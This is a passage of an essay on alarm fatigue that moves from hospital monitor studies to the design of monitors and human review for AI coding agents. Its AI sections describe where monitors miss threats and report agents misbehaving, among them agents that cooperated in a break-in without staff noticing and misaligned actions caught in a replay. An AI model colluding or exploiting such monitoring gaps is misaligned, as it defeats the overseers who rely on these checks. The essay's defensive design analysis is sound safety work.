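*Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues, 2021) describes an effort at the Mayo Clinic to reduce low-priority oxygen alarms that stopped without anyone silencing them. In an hour of observation, 128 of 131 such alarms had needed no intervention. Before changing anything, the team chose a measure of harm, the share of time babies spent in the target oxygen range of 90–95%. They then widened the alarm limits from 90–95% to 86–97%, doubled the alarm delay to 20 seconds and tried a new sensor. These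 alarms fell from 14 to 5 an hour per baby, while the babies still spent 50% of their time in the target range. That average could hide a few deeper or longer drops, although the monitors also had a separate critical alarm for oxygen below 80%.

### Whether staff responded better

Fewer alarms should help only if staff respond better to those that remain. In the Mayo Clinic's surveys, 37% of staff had witnessed a delayed response to an urgent situation because of alarm fatigue before the project, and 34% afterwards. That difference could easily be chance, although some staff in the later survey may have been recalling incidents from before the change. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* reports that a hospital switched off alarms for missed beats and several patterns of premature heartbeats in a transplant and cardiac unit, and trained the nurses,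 but this was not enough to reduce alarm fatigue.

A simulator study had a more encouraging result. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018) had 30 nurses and nursing assistants care for three mannequins while alarms sounded. Half heard 18 alarms, and the other half heard 11 because the researchers had removed seven that needed no action. The group with fewer alarms addressed 86.7% of them, compared with 68.9% in the other group, and made fewer mistakes in doing so.

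Those percentages don't show that participants answered more of the alarms that required action. Each version had eight such alarms. Participants answered about 12 of the 18 alarms in the full version and between nine and ten of the 11 in the shorter one, so they could have answered all eight in both. The researchers also knew in advance which alarms required no action, which hospital staff don't know.

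Hospitals can instead adjust alarms patient by patient, but this takes a lot of staff time. *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms* describes a randomised trial on eight children's wards. On four of them, staff discussed the patients with the most alarms at a daily safety meeting. Daily alarms for those children fell by 97 more than for children not discussed. Alarms across the wards as a whole did not fall, because staff discussed fewer than one child per ward per day and new patients kept arriving. The most common change was to stop monitoring a child, often because the original reason for monitoring had passed. None of the children discussed had a cardiac arrest, and the researchers judged that none of 26 other emergency calls resulted from the changes.

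Good default settings matter more than permission to change them, because in ordinary practice staff may adjust them too late. *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* found that staff changed the heart-rate limits for only half of patients, usually after the alarms had become a problem.

*Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (Fernandes, Miles and Lucena, 2020) reports that alarm delays cut false alarms by 25% to 67% across several studies. Drew and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that studies of delays had not measured patient outcomes. *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) still describes the safety effects of alarm management as uncertain.

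### A limit on harm, set in advance

A trial in Melbourne shows how to test for harm properly. Many hospitals put pressure sensors on beds and chairs that sound an alarm when a patient at risk of falling gets up. About half of these alarms are false, and a nurse who isn't already in the room takes about 65 seconds to arrive, by which time the patient may have fallen. In *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 18 wards to reduce or eliminate their use of these alarms, starting on staggered dates.

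Before the trial, managers and clinicians from the hospitals decided that two extra falls per 1,000 bed-days, on wards that averaged about ten, would outweigh the benefits of fewer alarms. The researchers checked every month whether the increase in falls had exceeded that limit, so that they could stop the trial if it had.

| | Estimated extra falls per 1,000 bed-days | Upper confidence limit | Within the margin of two? |
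|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer alarms | 0.22 | 2.00 | Just |
| No alarms | 0.90 | 3.68 | Not shown |

The first result passed only if rounding is ignored, and two features of the trial made it easier to pass. Wards often failed to follow their instructions, which makes the groups more alike and can hide a difference. The trial also counted falls among all patients, although only a minority had an alarm. On the wards that reduced alarm use, the share of patients with an alarm dropped by 7.6 percentage points. If all the extra falls were among the patients who lost their alarm, two extra falls per 1,000 bed-days across the ward would mean about 26 per 1,000 bed-days for those patients.

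An AI developer faces the same dilution when it raises a threshold. A slight rise in misses across all test attacks could come from a large rise in misses for one kind of attack, so the developer needs a margin for each serious kind as well as for the total.

### Waiting for a second signal

A delay in a hospital monitor lets it collect more evidence before raising an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* applies the same idea to computer users who set off an intrusion alarm. Hackers are rare, so acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring all alarms makes the detector useless.

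The paper derives the best time to wait before acting, but this policy is hard to apply in many situations. The paper therefore also derives a simpler "myopic" policy, which accounts only for the near future. In simulations, the myopic policy behaved much like the best one and did better than common alternatives such as m-strike policies, which act after a fixed number of alarms.

To see why the details of the rule matter, suppose the invented detector from earlier, with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, checks an agent several times and its errors are independent.

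| When the operator acts | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| On an alarm from a single check | 80% | 5% |
| If two checks both raise an alarm | 64% | 0.25% |
| If at least two of four checks raise an alarm | 97% | 1.4% |
| If any of four checks raises an alarm | 99.8% | 18.5% |

Requiring both of two checks to raise an alarm cuts false alarms to a twentieth but lets through many more threats. Requiring two alarms from four checks produces fewer false alarms and misses fewer threats than a single check, because the operator has four times as much evidence. The gain would be smaller in practice, since a detector that misclassifies one action is likely to misclassify similar ones.

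With this method, a threat may continue through three more checks before the operator acts. That delay could be acceptable for an agent that is slowly collecting files it doesn't need, but the method is no use against an agent that can delete a database with its next command.

### More context for the same detector

Giving checkers better information can reduce errors without adding delay. When Yang, Zhou and colleagues told the checkers of coding agents which files were off limits, both misses and wrong blocks fell sharply. Anthropic tried something similar with auto mode after a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, but published only half of the result.

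Apollo inserted its synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. The attacks covered data leaks, safety-related threats and a broad range of other failures. Anthropic then gave the classifier context that included the state of the user's code repository. The same command to discard recent changes is harmless if the user has saved them elsewhere and destructive if not.

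The change cut misses from 12% to 7%, but it also introduced a few new ones. If the old version missed 12 of every 100 attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new one would catch about six of those 12 but miss about two that the old version caught, leaving eight misses. It is good practice to report the gains and losses separately, because the net figure alone would hide the two new misses.

Anthropic could easily have measured the missing false-alarm rate. Running the old and new versions on the 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its original estimate would have revealed any large increase. The August biology update for Fable 5 has the opposite gap, because blocked requests fell sharply but no miss rate was published.

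Another of Anthropic's recent changes probably adds false alarms by design. The classifier should now never approve certain actions, such as sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks for them. A user with a legitimate reason has to run the command personally or switch out of auto mode. Switching out also stops the classifier from checking the agent's other actions until the user switches back.

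### Sorting alarms by severity

An operator can also keep a sensitive detector but send people only the most serious alarms. OpenAI does this with the monitor for its internal coding agents. The 1,000 or so moderate-severity alerts mentioned earlier came to roughly seven a day, few enough to read carefully. OpenAI sends higher-severity cases for human review within 30 minutes.

Sorting alerts by severity doesn't improve detection, and a real threat that the monitor grades as minor may get no more attention than one it never flagged. Suppose the log holds 100,000 alerts graded as minor, and ten of them are actually serious. A reviewer who reads a random 500 has about a 5% chance of finding at least one of the ten.

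OpenAI's monitor flagged everything that employees had reported on their own, along with other cases. This gives some evidence about how much the monitor misses, because the employees didn't rely on it to notice a problem. But if there were 30 such reports, the monitor could catch all of them and still miss almost 10% of similar cases. Employees are also most likely to report conspicuous misbehaviour, which is probably the easiest kind for a monitor to detect.

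For agents that work for many hours, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. The first version was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt less often "without weakening the safeguards".

The published evidence can't confirm that the tuning let no threats back in. Before restoring access to the model, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It gave no numbers, and a test of past misbehaviour can't measure false alarms. OpenAI also did not report repeating the replay after the tuning.

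OpenAI added that it had observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. That is weak evidence that it had missed no threats, because the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in that same month had cooperated for much longer without employees noticing.

### A design for a million actions a day

The company described earlier could combine several of these remedies. Its agents take a million actions a day, ten of which are dangerous. At the one of its two settings that raises fewer alarms, its monitor catches 8.3 dangerous actions a day and raises 4,000 false alarms.

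The company starts with the number of cases its reviewers can examine properly. Suppose it has five reviewers who each work eight hours a day and spend five minutes on a case. Together they can examine 480 cases a day, far fewer than 4,000. The company sets aside 80 of those cases for tests and audits, which leaves 400 for alarms.

The company then sets the threshold for human review so that about 400 actions a day exceed it. If the monitor's scores follow bell curves of equal width, these 400 would include six of the ten dangerous actions. Using this threshold for every response would let through two more threats a day than the quieter setting. But the company can block an action without asking a reviewer, so it can keep the lower threshold for blocks and use the higher one only for reviews. It can also set a third, still higher threshold for stopping the whole session.

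| Response | False alarms a day | Dangerous actions caught a day | Share of alarms that are true | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the action and let the agent try again | 4,000 | 8.3 | 1 in 480 | Usually one retry |
| Also ask a reviewer to examine the session | 394 | 6 | 1 in 67 | Five minutes of a reviewer's time |
| Also stop the session at once | 10 | 2.6 | 1 in 5 | Interrupted work |

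The last row makes sense under the earlier rule for immediate stops if a real threat would do more than about four times as much harm during a review as stopping a harmless session does. The company would have to replace these starting figures with its own measurements, because the bell curves are least reliable at very high scores.

To measure how well reviewers respond, the company adds 20 planted threats to their queue each day, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues recommend. These are records of staged attacks, so approving one does no damage. If reviewers catch 90% of the 140 they see in a week, the company knows the reviewers' detection rate for such cases to within about five percentage points. If the rate falls in a week with more alarms, the company should raise the review threshold or hire more reviewers.

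The planted threats also change what the company is measuring. Six of the original 400 alarms are real, and adding 20 planted threats makes 26 of 420 real or staged, so a reviewer finds something about four times as often. This may keep reviewers more alert, which is a good reason to continue the tests permanently. If the company stopped, its earlier measurements would probably overstate how well reviewers perform without the tests.

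Estimating what the monitor misses is harder. At the lowest threshold, it leaves 996,000 actions a day unflagged, of which 1.7 are dangerous. If reviewers used their remaining 60 cases a day to examine unflagged actions at random, they would find a dangerous one about once in 27 years. If they found none in a year, they could conclude only that the monitor was probably missing fewer than about 140 a day.

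A better plan is to look where misses are most likely. Under the same bell curves, about 1.6 of the 1.7 missed threats are among the 81,000 actions that score just below the threshold. A slower, more careful model could reread these overnight and pass the 60 most suspicious to reviewers. If half of the missed threats were among those 60, reviewers would find five or six a week. It would be too late to block them, but the company could repair the damage and learn what the monitor had overlooked. Threats that both models rate as harmless would stay hidden, so the company should still examine a few actions at random.

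### Reporting both errors after every change

The company also needs a rule that nobody can lower a threshold or add a detector after an incident without reporting how the change affected both misses and false alarms.

False alarms are easy to measure when threats are this rare. The company can run the new version silently alongside the old one for a day and count the alarms from each. Since only about eight of 4,000 alarms are true, almost any increase must come from false alarms. A developer with ordinary traffic to test on has little excuse for not reporting this number.

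Measuring misses takes more work because the company has to create the threats. Suppose it wants to raise a threshold and has decided in advance, as the Melbourne hospitals did, to accept a fall in detection of at most five percentage points. It would need about 700 test attacks for each version of the monitor to have a good chance of ruling out a larger fall, or fewer if it ran the same attacks on both. The tests don't need reviewers, since the company only has to record whether the monitor flags each attack.

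Reporting false alarms alongside misses can reverse a decision. Suppose that after an incident, an engineer proposes a tripwire that would send reviewers one more dangerous action every two days and 200 more false alarms a day. The tripwire would look worthwhile in an incident report that counted only misses. But reviewers can still examine only 400 of the 600 daily alarms. If they can't tell which alarms matter most, and they recognise 90% of the threats they examine, they would find 3.9 threats a day instead of 5.4.

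The company could still use the tripwire to block matching actions without sending them to reviewers, if the agents can usually find another way to do the task. Or it could rank the tripwire's alarms with the others for the same 400 places, so that reviewers see them only when they look more suspicious than the alarms they displace.

If the company switches to the more sensitive setting during a suspected attack, it should also set a date for switching back.

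### When one miss would be a catastrophe

This design depends on threats that are common enough to measure and misses that the company can survive. It works poorly for an attack that might happen once in ten years and kill many people. A change that reduced detection of such attacks from 95% to 80% would cause one additional miss about every 67 years, so the company would never learn from experience that the change had been a mistake.

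The company would have to rely on test attacks, which show how the monitor handles the methods its testers thought of, but a real attacker may use a different one. Passing 1,000 tests therefore can't establish that the monitor would miss fewer than one real attack in 1,000. The tests also don't measure how often real attacks will occur, and without that base rate, the company can't calculate the threshold that minimises the total cost.

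The company should also decide how much review the danger justifies before it considers how many reviewers it has. In the example, it has only five reviewers, so four of the ten dangerous actions never reach one. That may be tolerable if the usual result is a deleted test file. If any of the four could be catastrophic, the company should hire enough people to do the review that the danger justifies, or block suspicious actions by default and accept many more false alarms. Anthropic made the second choice when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked.

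Even that may not be enough for agents, because the more sensitive setting would wrongly block 85,000 actions a day and still miss a dangerous one about every day and a half. The company would do better to remove the agent's ability to cause the worst outcomes. An agent with no password for the production database can't delete it, whatever score the monitor gives its commands. These restrictions also stop some legitimate work, and a person then has to do that work or grant access for a single task. But requests for access to a few critical systems should be far rarer than alarms about a million actions, so reviewers could examine each one properly.
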